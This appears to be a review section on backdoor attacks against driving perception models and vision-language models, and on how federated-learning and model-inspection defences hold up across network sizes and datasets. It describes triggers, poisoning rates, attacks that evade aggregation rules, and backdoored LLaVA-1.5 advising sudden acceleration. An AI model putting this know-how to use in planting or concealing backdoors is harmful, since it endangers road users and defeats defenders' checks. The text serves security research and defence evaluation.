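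Researchers should also test backdoors on more than one dataset and architecture before drawing conclusions about cars. Pavlitska and colleagues' eight networks and two datasets would be a good starting point, since the networks are all small enough to train many times. Adding the same yellow square to the same share of training images for all 16 combinations of network and dataset would show whether LISA-CNN's response to backdoors is as unusual as its response to stickers.

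## Do backdoors survive in complete perception systems?

Backdoors can survive most of the steps between a laboratory classifier and a working system, though often in a weaker form. Researchers have mostly tested these steps one at a time. Ordinary objects can act as triggers, and backdoors work in object detectors, lane detectors and language models that give driving advice. Retraining on enough clean data can remove the backdoors. A backdoor changed where a vehicle went in only one of the studies below.

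### Ordinary objects as triggers

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues tested whether everyday objects could trigger a backdoor in face recognition (*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, 2020). They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without seven objects, indoors and outdoors. They started from three networks already trained on faces, all larger than the digit classifier, and retrained only the last two layers. A quarter of the training images showed the trigger and had the attacker's label. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

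| Trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% |

Networks without a backdoor scored about 10%, as expected with ten people and one target. The earrings worked best on DenseNet, but they also cut its clean accuracy to 63%, so anyone who tested the network would have noticed a problem.

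Earrings failed as triggers because of their position. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved them onto the face, the attack success rate on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. Moving sunglasses off the face lowered it from 99% to 81%. The networks had learned to recognise people from the middle of the face, so objects at the edge had little effect. A bright pixel works in the corner of a digit image, so experiments with corner triggers can't show where a real object would have to go.

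The attacker may not need training photographs of real trigger objects. Wenger and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with digitally added sunglasses and bandanas, and real sunglasses and bandanas then triggered the backdoor about as often as the digital versions. Some objects became less reliable triggers when the attacker controlled less of the data. When the attacker supplied the images for only ten of 75 people and poisoned a quarter of those images, sunglasses still triggered the backdoor every time, but white tape did so only 68% of the time.

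### Sunglasses and blue caps in federated training

In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath and colleagues tested natural-looking triggers in federated learning with an attack called SABLE. Two of the eight clients in every round were malicious. In the first task, each client had 1,000 celebrity photographs to sort into four hair colours. The attacker used an image-editing model to add sunglasses to 300 of each malicious client's photographs and labelled them all as black hair. In the second task, each client had 500 images of German traffic signs. Each malicious client had 100 images of stop signs with a small blue cap symbol added just above the plate, and these were labelled as a different sign.

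The next table shows clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) for plain averaging and four robust aggregation rules. A standard VGG-16 has about 138 million parameters, roughly 12 times as many as ResNet-18.

| How the server combined updates | ResNet-18, hair colour | VGG-16, hair colour | VGG-16, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 84.5% / 81.3% | 87.0% / 91.7% | 97.4% / 100% |
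| Trimmed Mean | 85.1% / 86.5% | 80.5% / 83.6% | 96.6% / 99.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 79.5% / 84.5% | 80.9% / 94.5% | 92.5% / 98.4% |
| FLAME | 83.7% / 59.8% | 79.5% / 80.2% | 96.7% / 99.4% |
| FilterFL | 82.6% / 87.8% | 90.8% / 78.1% | 72.9% / 90.0% |

The natural trigger alone doesn't explain these results. An ordinary backdoor with the same sunglasses reached only 52.1% on ResNet-18 against Multi-Krum, compared with SABLE's 84.5%. SABLE did better because its malicious clients keep their updates close to the global model while training it to represent triggered and clean images differently. This had a cost. With Multi-Krum and only the six honest clients, ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 87.5%, eight points higher than under SABLE. (FilterFL's low accuracy on traffic signs isn't mainly SABLE's doing, since the honest clients alone reached only 78.9% with it.)

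A quarter of all updates were malicious, far more than an attacker could expect among millions of phones. Herath and colleagues also tested a ten-client version, where the attack success rate rose steadily to 100% as they increased the share of malicious clients from 10% to 40%.

SABLE's triggers were also synthetic. The same editing model produced them for training and testing, so the sunglasses probably looked more alike than real ones would. The face-recognition results suggest that real sunglasses might still work, but the experiment included no photographs of a stop sign with a real blue cap on it.

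### When the output is a set of boxes

An object detector can put more than one box on the same object, so a backdoored detector might label a stop sign as a speed limit sign in one box and still label it as a stop sign in another.

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, show how often this happens. They count a box as a detection of an object if the two overlap enough, meaning that the area they share is more than half the area they cover together. They then report two rates:

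$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered objects detected as the target class}}{\text{all triggered objects}} \qquad \text{TDR} = \frac{\text{triggered objects still detected as their true class}}{\text{all triggered objects}}$$

TDR stands for true detection rate. Both rates can be close to 100% at once, which is impossible for a classifier.

The next table shows results for BadDet, an earlier attack that changes only the training data. Dunnett and colleagues trained four detectors on street scenes with blue squares digitally added to traffic signs. They tested the detectors on similar edited images and then on photographs of real signs with physical triggers. DINO is a transformer, and the others are convolutional.

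| Detector | ASR, edited images | ASR, real signs | TDR, edited images | TDR, real signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.3% | 79.8% | 34.5% | 81.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.7% | 94.1% | 85.7% | 99.0% |
| DINO | 94.1% | 79.8% | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| YOLOv5 | 96.6% | 82.1% | 3.1% | 21.8% |

Faster R-CNN had the highest attack success rate (ASR) with a real trigger, but it also detected the correct sign 99% of the time. The effect on a car would therefore depend on how the rest of the system chose between two contradictory boxes. YOLOv5 had a lower ASR but usually failed to detect the correct sign, which is probably more dangerous.

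Hiding an object is harder. Attacks that only poisoned the data hid at most 13% of signs from Faster R-CNN, even in edited images. Dunnett and colleagues designed a stronger attack that also changes the training loss, so the attacker has to control training. It hid 93% to 98% of signs in edited images but only 60% to 85% of real ones, depending on the detector. These figures may be too high, because a sign counts as hidden whenever the detector misses its true class, even if it detects a different sign there.

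The drop from edited images to real signs contrasts with the face experiments, where digital and real objects worked about equally well. Trigger size may explain the difference, since sunglasses cover much of a face that fills the picture, whereas the blue squares were between 4 and 24 pixels wide. Training on pictures of real triggers can help. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) did this in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, and their videos show a detector labelling give-way signs as 110 km/h speed-limit signs and cars as motorcycles.

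### A heart in fluorescent ink

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FIGhost*, drew a heart on traffic signs as the trigger. The ink is transparent until an ultraviolet lamp turns it red, so an attacker can switch the trigger on and off. They tested the attack on two detectors and two vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The attacker wanted the models to miss a sign, see a stop sign on a blank board, or mistake another sign for a stop sign.

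A vision-language model misses a sign when it answers that there is no sign and that the car should continue as before. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on 104 real-world images for models trained on German signs.

| Attacker's goal | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11 | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a sign | 99.0% | 98.1% | 100% | 97.1% |
| Create a stop sign | 97.1% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
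| Turn another sign into a stop sign | 100% | 96.2% | 100% | 96.2% |

At worst, the attack failed on six of the 104 images. Models trained on Chinese signs gave similar results. The backdoor therefore worked about as well in language models with billions of parameters as in detectors, although the attacker controlled the training in both cases.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. The signs were 60 centimetres wide, and the camera (an iPhone) and the lamp were both five metres away. Success fell significantly when the camera was more than 20 metres from the sign. Yuan, Xu and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because a car acts on a sign only once it is close enough to recognise it. But a car that stores earlier detections might have recorded the real sign before its camera could detect the heart.

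Bright light weakened the ink too. At 3,000 lux, the attack success rate was 84% to 90% on the three models tested. Full daylight is usually above 10,000 lux, yet the reported rate in sunny weather was 91% to 96%. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the sign was in shade.

### Lanes and driving advice

A lane detector's output is a set of curves, and a curve can be slightly or badly wrong. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, therefore measured how far the backdoor turned the predicted direction of travel:

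$$\alpha = \arccos \frac{\overrightarrow{P_s P_g} \cdot \overrightarrow{P_s P_t}}{\lVert \overrightarrow{P_s P_g} \rVert \, \lVert \overrightarrow{P_s P_t} \rVert}$$

Here $P_s$ is the vehicle's position, $P_g$ is the true destination in the current camera frame, and $P_t$ is the predicted destination. A perfect prediction gives an angle of zero. The angle measures the model's error within the frame, so the vehicle wouldn't necessarily turn by that angle.

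Han and colleagues tested backdoors in four lane detectors that work in different ways. The trigger was a pair of traffic cones beside the lane, one upright and one on its side. With the cones present, detectors without a backdoor had average errors of 0.8 to 3.1 degrees. Poisoning 20 of the 3,626 training images raised the range to 15.8–24.6 degrees, and poisoning 100 raised it to 20.8–25.4. Poisoning five times as many images made little difference, which fits the evidence from classifiers that a simple trigger needs few examples.

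But each lane detector was tested on only 50 images with the trigger, and roads vary widely. In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) report that existing lane backdoors work less well when the viewpoint, weather or light changes. Their own attack uses a trigger that looks like spots of mud on the road or lens and has no fixed shape. Its attack success rate was about 25% higher on average than those of the other attacks.

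Attack success is hardest to define when the model outputs a sentence, because it can phrase the same dangerous advice in many ways. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) asked models what a car should do in a scene. They counted an attack as successful if the model recommended the attacker's chosen action, either sudden braking or sudden acceleration. In edited street scenes, the attack success rate ranged from 57% to 90%, depending on the model, the action and the trigger object. In 100 real photographs of people with balloons, the backdoored LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration 92% of the time.

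Ni and colleagues also measured a false attack rate, the share of ordinary images that produce the dangerous advice. When they trained a model only on triggered images with a football, its ASR and false attack rate were both 100%, because it had learned to give the same dangerous advice for every scene. In the finished attack, the false attack rate was below 4% in every case.

On average, LLaVA-1.5 was easier to backdoor than MiniGPT-4. Ni and colleagues suggest this is because training adjusted the language part of LLaVA-1.5 but not that of MiniGPT-4. As with Abad and colleagues' AlexNet, which parameters are trained may matter as much as how many the model has.

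### Fine-tuning, pruning and rounding

Developers usually change a model before putting it in a product. They may fine-tune it on their own data, remove some of its neurons or weights (pruning), and store the remaining weights with fewer bits (quantisation). Any of these steps could damage a backdoor by accident.

Fine-tuning has the clearest effect, but the size of the effect depends on the amount of data. Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, about 2% or 4% of the training set, ten times for each setting. The attack still hid more than 40% of signs in most cases, compared with over 90% before fine-tuning. Ni and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 600 to 3,000 clean driving images, and with 3,000 the attack success rate fell to nearly zero.

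The models and tasks differ, so these results don't show how many images would always be enough to remove a backdoor. They suggest that a test with 100 images is a poor guide to what happens when a company retrains a model on thousands. But a company that buys a finished model to avoid that retraining may leave the backdoor in place. Ni and colleagues point out that their defence takes about as much effort as fine-tuning a clean model for driving.

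Pruning was less effective against the lane backdoor. Han and colleagues removed the neurons with the lowest average activity from one of their lane detectors and then fine-tuned it. Removing a few neurons left the backdoor working, while removing many also ruined the model's performance on clean images. This suggests that the backdoor shared neurons with ordinary lane detection, whereas Gu and colleagues found neurons dedicated to the trigger in their sign detector.

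In *PatchBackdoor*, Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2023) attacked models without changing them. They put a computed patch permanently in the camera's view, which made the model misclassify images when a second object appeared. The attack remained effective on models with up to 90% of their weights pruned. Because it is closer to an evasion attack, this result doesn't show that a backdoor planted in training survives pruning.

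Quantisation has much less evidence behind it. Abbasi and colleagues write that some backdoors inserted directly into a model's weights can survive fine-tuning or compression, but they give no figures. A simple calculation shows how much rounding changes the weights. If $b$ is the number of bits and $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight in a layer, a common method rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of $\Delta$:

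$$\Delta = \frac{w_{\max}}{2^{\,b-1} - 1}, \qquad |\hat{w} - w| \le \frac{\Delta}{2}$$

Rounding the weights to 8 bits changes each one by at most 0.4% of the largest weight. At 4 bits, the limit is 7%. Since 8-bit rounding usually has little effect on clean accuracy, it will probably have little effect on a strong backdoor. The effect of 4-bit rounding is harder to predict. Researchers could easily test whether a backdoor survives by measuring the network's ASR before and after rounding to the number of bits the device uses.

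### Several frames and several sensors

A tracker links detections of moving objects from one frame to the next and can keep an object in memory for a while after the detector loses it, as some cars do with signs. A backdoor that hides a pedestrian from the detector in only a few frames may therefore have no effect.

A large trigger can get around this if it is visible from the start, because the tracker has no earlier detections to use if the detector never finds the person. In *Dangerous Cloaking*, Hua Ma and colleagues (2022) tested natural objects such as T-shirts as triggers that hide people from detectors. They used four detectors and 19 videos totalling about 11,800 frames, and report that the backdoor withstood changes in movement, distance, angle and lighting.

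Detectors also filter their own output. They often propose several boxes for one object, and non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box and deletes those that overlap it. This step is not a reliable safeguard against backdoors, because the backdoor in *Phantom* (2026) interferes with it when certain objects interact in the scene. The backdoor can make objects appear, disappear or move, and the paper reports that it also works in physical environments.

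A second sensor could help, depending on how the system combines the two. Suppose a backdoor hides a pedestrian from the camera 95% of the time, and radar independently misses the pedestrian 10% of the time. If the car brakes when either sensor detects someone, the attack succeeds only when both fail:

$$0.95 \times 0.10 = 9.5\%$$

If the car brakes only when the camera and radar agree, the attack succeeds 95.5% of the time ($1 - 0.05 \times 0.90$). Radar can't read a speed limit, though, so it can't catch most of the traffic-sign attacks. A second camera that feeds the same model is exposed to the same backdoor.

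Models that use other sensors can also have backdoors. *Physical Backdoor* (Yin, 2024) reports an attack success rate of up to 98.38% for temperature-based triggers, using a thermal infrared camera at a traffic intersection and in a car park. The test used only one kind of sensor, so it doesn't show what would happen if an ordinary camera's output conflicted with the thermal camera's.

### Which tests reached the road?

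Most of these experiments measured only the model's output. Yuan, Xu and colleagues state that they tested AI components, not a whole vehicle. The 92% in the balloon test is a share of written answers. In the systems that Ni and colleagues describe, a separate planning module turns such answers into steering and braking. A planner that checks for collisions might reject advice to accelerate towards a child.

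The lane-detection study went furthest in testing a complete system. Han and colleagues ran their backdoored models on two vehicles with off-the-shelf driving software, a Baidu Apollo development car and a smaller unmanned ground vehicle. When the smaller vehicle reached the cones, it mistook a right turn for a left turn, drove left and hit the trees beside the road. This shows that an error caused by a backdoor in a perception model can pass through planning and control and cause a crash. But they present the road tests as images and videos without a success rate, so readers can't estimate how often such a crash would happen. Research vehicles may also lack the extra sensors and safety checks of production cars.

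None of these studies documents a backdoor in a commercial perception product. The researchers planted every backdoor they studied. The tests on production cars used evasion attacks and weren't designed to find backdoors. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that no commercial product has a backdoor, because outsiders can rarely inspect a car maker's model.

Researchers disagree about how easily an attacker could plant a backdoor in a driving company's model. Yuan, Kong and colleagues say that most driving companies collect and filter their own data, don't outsource training, and can keep the finished model in read-only memory. But Han and colleagues say that driving developers commonly pay outside firms to annotate their images. An attacker at one of those firms could poison 20 images without access to the company's computers.

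## Do defences tested on small networks protect larger ones?

Defences tested on small networks don't reliably protect larger ones. Many defences that work on handwritten digits fail on photographs, and a few that protect larger networks fail on small ones. The dataset often seems to matter more than the number of parameters, though most comparisons change both at once.

### How a server limits a malicious update

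Sun and colleagues tested norm clipping, a robust aggregation rule that limits the length of each client's update. Two other such rules, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, compare the clients' updates with one another.

Trimmed mean handles one parameter at a time. The server sorts the clients' values for that parameter, discards the largest and smallest, and averages the rest. Suppose five clients return changes of 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 2.00, and the last client is malicious:

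$$\text{plain mean} = \frac{0.09+0.10+0.11+0.12+2.00}{5} = 0.484 \qquad \text{trimmed mean} = \frac{0.10+0.11+0.12}{3} = 0.11$$

The four honest values average 0.105. Whatever number the attacker sends, the trimmed mean stays between 0.10 and 0.11.

This protection weakens as the honest clients' values spread out, which happens when clients hold different kinds of data. Honest values of −0.40, 0.00, 0.22 and 0.60 also average 0.105, but the attacker can now move the trimmed mean anywhere between −0.06 and 0.27, a range 33 times as wide. Small shifts also add up over many parameters, as *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out about a similar rule based on medians.

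Multi-Krum compares whole updates. For each update $\Delta_i$, the server adds up the squared distances to its nearest neighbours:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$, $n$ is the number of clients, and $f$ is the number of clients the server assumes are malicious. The server keeps the updates with the lowest scores and averages them. If the first five numbers above were complete updates and $f$ were 1, each would be scored against its two closest neighbours. The honest updates would score 0.0002 or 0.0005 and the malicious one about 7.1. Averaging the four with the lowest scores would give 0.105, the same as the honest average. The method fails when malicious updates resemble honest ones, as they do in Herath and colleagues' SABLE attack.

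### How developers inspect and repair a model

A developer can look for a backdoor in a finished model without knowing the trigger. Neural Cleanse, a widely used method, searches for a small patch that makes the model assign images of every kind to one class $t$:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; L\big(F((1-m)\odot x + m \odot p),\; t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The mask $m$ sets where the patch goes, $p$ is its pattern, and the last term keeps the patch small. The developer repeats the search for every class and suspects any class that needs an unusually small patch. That takes ten searches for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, so the method needs far more computation on realistic tasks.

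A developer can repair a backdoored model by fine-tuning it on clean images or pruning neurons that clean images barely activate. Fenaux and colleagues argue that repair works best when the backdoor has changed the model only slightly, because undoing a large change also damages what the model has learned about its real task. Robust aggregation works best against large changes, which are the easiest to spot. They therefore recommend using one defence of each kind. Fine-tuning requires the server to have some clean data, which many federated systems are designed to avoid.

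Other defences act earlier, by filtering the training data or changing how the model trains.

### Why an easy dataset can make a weak defence look strong

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences for federated learning. About 30% relied on MNIST, about half gave every client the same mix of data, and only 24% tested the cross-device setting. About 40% used simple attacks, such as flipping labels, that earlier work had shown to be weak.

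On an easy dataset, honest updates tend to be similar, so a malicious one stands out. The model may also learn the task so quickly that an attack has little time to do damage. A test on such a dataset can't show whether an attack failed because of the defence or because the task was easy.

Khan and colleagues retested trimmed mean with 20% of clients malicious. On MNIST, accuracy fell by less than 1%, though another passage reports a fall from 98% to 96%. On CIFAR-10, it fell by as much as 50%. The CIFAR-10 network, ResNet20, is also small, so exposing the weakness doesn't require a large network.

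Khan and colleagues' test of FLDetector separates the effect of the data from that of the network more clearly, because they used the same small convolutional network for MNIST, pictures of clothing and FEMNIST's handwritten characters. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients whose updates differ too much from the prediction. It made no mistakes on the first two datasets, even after they added noise to the images or labels, but it missed every malicious client on FEMNIST. They attribute this to the variety of handwriting, which spreads out the honest updates.

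Uneven data weakened trimmed mean in the same way. When the clothing pictures were divided very unevenly, accuracy was 86% without an attack, 59% under one attack and 51% under a stronger one. When they were divided less unevenly, accuracy under the first attack was 80%.

Khan and colleagues used only untargeted attacks, so these figures don't measure protection against backdoors. MNIST isn't easy to protect from backdoors. In Heyi Zhang, Yule Liu and colleagues' *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2025), targeted attacks, most of them backdoors, had an average attack success rate (ASR) on MNIST of 69% against trimmed mean and 77% against plain averaging. A researcher who saw only the tiny loss of accuracy on MNIST would badly overestimate how well trimmed mean protects against backdoors.

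The number of clients can also make a defence's test results misleading. Khan and colleagues simulated a text task with about 300,000 clients, of which 50 took part in each round. Plain averaging lost no accuracy when fewer than 2% of clients were malicious, so any defence would have appeared to work. FLDetector wouldn't work in this setting because most clients take part too rarely to build up a history.

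### Most defences failed on ImageNet

Research on backdoors outside federated learning is also biased towards easy datasets. In *The Last Line of Defense* (November 2025), Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. More than 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used ImageNet-1K.

They then ran 16 defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with three convolutional networks and the transformer ViT-B/16. The table compares five of the defences. The CIFAR-100 figures are averages over networks and attacks with 1% of the images poisoned.

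| Defence | What it does | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy / ASR | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Sift | Looks for clean training images before training | 12.3% / 22.7% | Clean accuracy of about 66–80%, ASR of 1% or less |
| NAD | Retrains the model to imitate a copy fine-tuned on clean images | 64.5% / 33.2% | Clean accuracy near zero |
| I-BAU | Finds trigger-like changes and trains the model to ignore them | 40.2% / 24.6% | Clean accuracy near zero |
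| PDB | Plants a protective backdoor to override the attacker's | 64.8% / 36.7% | Did not finish in 10 hours |
| BadExpert | Flags suspicious images when the model is in use | 82.1% / 73.9% | Most backdoors still worked |

Only Meta-Sift worked on ImageNet-1K. PDB failed there, although it had been among the best on MNIST, with a clean accuracy of about 99% and an attack success rate below 10%. A defence can also fail on an easier dataset and work on a harder one. With Meta-Sift, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 12.6% even without an attack, so a researcher who stopped there would have rejected the one method that worked on ImageNet.

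A low ASR can also be misleading on its own. Another defence, AIBD, cut the ASR on CIFAR-100 to 0.1% at the same poisoning rate, but it did so by leaving the model unable to classify most images correctly (clean accuracy was 2.9%).

The effect of the network can depend on the dataset, as the results for ViT-B/16 show. On CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 did worst of the four networks with many defences. Trap and Replace, for example, cut the attack success rate to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on ViT-B/16. Abad and colleagues see this as a sign that researchers had tuned the method for convolutional networks. On ImageNet-1K, however, ViT-B/16 with Meta-Sift gave the most usable result, with high clean accuracy and almost no successful attacks.

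Abad and colleagues suggest that the transformer's capacity and design help only if the defence can cope with a large dataset. This is plausible because transformers have no built-in preference for patterns among neighbouring pixels and usually need more images to learn them. CIFAR-100 has only 50,000 training images, so a defence that discards images or disturbs training could do more harm there than on ImageNet. No experiment in the study isolates this cause.

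Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they admit probably understates what some methods can do. Better tuning might have prevented NAD from failing on ImageNet or Meta-Sift from failing on CIFAR-100. A company that doesn't know what attack to expect would also struggle to choose settings, though it could at least notice that clean accuracy had collapsed.

### Defences that fail on smaller networks

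A defence that works on a large network may not protect a small device either. In *Efficient Backdoor Defense for Federated Learning with Partial Model Inspection*, Wilkerson, Lama and colleagues compared defences on CIFAR-10 using two networks, a simple convolutional network with 537,610 parameters and ResNet-9, which usually has about 6.6 million. One client in ten was malicious, and all clients had similar data.

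| Defence | 0.54 million parameters: clean accuracy / ASR | ResNet-9: clean accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 79.5% / 91.0% | 85.1% / 43.2% |
| Lockdown | 53.7% / 69.5% | 85.1% / 6.3% |
| Robust learning rate (RLR) | 54.1% / 3.6% | 57.5% / 8.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 79.5% / 99.8% | 76.1% / 47.7% |
| Bias outlier detection (BOD) | 73.7% / 8.3% | 77.9% / 12.4% |

In Lockdown, each client trains only part of the network, and the server removes parameters that too few clients have kept. This cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 85% on ResNet-9 without reducing clean accuracy. On the smaller network, it cut the ASR by only 24% and lowered accuracy by almost 26 points. Wilkerson and colleagues say this way of choosing which parameters to remove becomes less reliable in smaller models. A small network may have too few spare parameters to keep the backdoor separate from ordinary recognition,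 so removing the backdoor also damages recognition.

This comparison doesn't isolate size, because the two networks also differ in design. Wilkerson and colleagues were also promoting a rival defence, BOD, which looks for unusual changes in the biases of the last layer (ten numbers per client on CIFAR-10). But Lockdown also left an ASR of 69% on a third network, which had about 1.2 million parameters and classified pictures of clothing, so its failure wasn't limited to one model. On handwriting from many people, the ASR under BOD rose from 0.84% when 10% of clients were malicious to 98.7% when 30% were.

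### How stable are the rankings?

The broad ranking of federated defences is fairly stable between small and larger tasks, but the best defence often changes. Heyi Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences on LeNet-5 with MNIST and on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, and 15 ran on both. The next table shows where some of those 15 rank by average ASR over seven targeted attacks.

| Defence | MNIST, LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
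|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 18.8% (1st) | 46.3% (8th) |
| FLAME | 22.2% (2nd) | 17.9% (5th) |
| Bulyan | 27.8% (3rd) | 11.3% (3rd) |
| Multi-Krum | 32.5% (5th) | 8.6% (1st) |
| DnC | 53.2% (9th) | 17.6% (4th) |
| Trimmed mean | 69.2% (11th) | 62.2% (13th) |

The rank correlation over all 15 is about 0.78, where 1 would mean an identical order. A researcher testing on MNIST would have been right to avoid trimmed mean, but would also have favoured FLTrust, which gives more weight to clients whose updates resemble one the server computes from its own clean data. FLTrust left an ASR of 46% on CIFAR-10, not far below the 58% with plain averaging.

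The type of attack can also change the order. The next table shows how four aggregation rules changed the ASR of Dao and colleagues' fixed patch on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 and on LeNet with handwriting. In the single-round attack, the malicious clients all sent enlarged updates at once. Krum works like Multi-Krum but keeps only one update.

| Server's rule | Repeated attack: CIFAR-10 / handwriting | Single-round attack: CIFAR-10 / handwriting |
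|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% / 65.2% | 99.4% / 87.6% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% / 66.9% | 0.0% / 0.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% / 85.6% | 0.8% / 0.5% |
| Median | 59.5% / 26.4% | 49.8% / 0.7% |
| Krum | 5.1% / 0.2% | 75.8% / 0.6% |

On handwriting, all four defences stopped the single-round attack, so those results gave no reason to prefer one. On CIFAR-10, the median and Krum failed badly. According to Dao and colleagues, Krum chose a malicious update because the enlarged malicious updates were close to one another. Against the repeated attack, trimmed mean was worse than no defence on both datasets, perhaps because it also discarded values from honest participants that would have weakened the backdoor.

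The ranking of methods for detecting malicious updates also reversed between datasets. Against the fixed patch, Multi-Krum caught 83% of malicious updates on CIFAR-10 but only 26% on handwriting. DeepSight, which looks for signs of what data each client trained on, caught 10% on CIFAR-10 and 94% on handwriting. Catching most malicious updates may not be enough to stop an attack. Multi-Krum caught 82% of them in the IBA attack on CIFAR-10, yet the ASR was still 100%. IBA's computed trigger reached an ASR of up to 60% before any poisoning began, so part of its success was evasion, which no aggregation rule is designed to stop.

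Multi-Krum's results also vary between studies, so knowing which defence was used is not enough to predict how well it will work. On CIFAR-10, it left an average ASR of 8.6% in Heyi Zhang and colleagues' tests and 99.8% on Wilkerson and colleagues' smaller network. The attacks differed as well as the networks. Wilkerson and colleagues' attacker wanted the model to mistake only dogs for horses, which may have kept the malicious update close to the honest ones.

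### What a sound evaluation would include

Neither Dao and colleagues nor Heyi Zhang and colleagues tested every network on every dataset. A better experiment would test ResNet-18, a transformer and a network with about half a million parameters, each on both an easy and a hard dataset.

The test also needs runs without a defence, to show how much the defence contributes, and runs without an attack, to show how much the defence degrades the model when no one is attacking it. In one such comparison by Dao and colleagues, RLR reduced accuracy from 74.8% to 27.9%. RLR reverses the change to any parameter on which too few clients agree, which can also undo honest learning when clients hold different data.

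Tests of a defence should include at least one attack designed to evade it. Khan and colleagues tested the defence FLDetector this way by having malicious clients send updates close to what the server would predict. FLDetector then missed malicious clients in all but one of their settings. Only about 58% of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed considered an attacker who adapts to the defence.

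Researchers should run each setting several times. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences, although clean accuracy was mostly stable. Researchers should also give every defence the same amount of tuning, report how long it takes, and check accuracy for each class and client, because one client's model can stop working even when the average is good.

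With four defences, three attacks and five runs per setting, the full test would take:

$$3 \text{ networks} \times 2 \text{ datasets} \times (4+1) \text{ defences} \times (3+1) \text{ attacks} \times 5 \text{ runs} = 600 \text{ experiments}$$

The extra one in each bracket counts the run without a defence or an attack. Abad and colleagues' 2,798 successful experiments took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each. At that rate, 600 experiments would take about 36 days on one machine, or just over a week on four.
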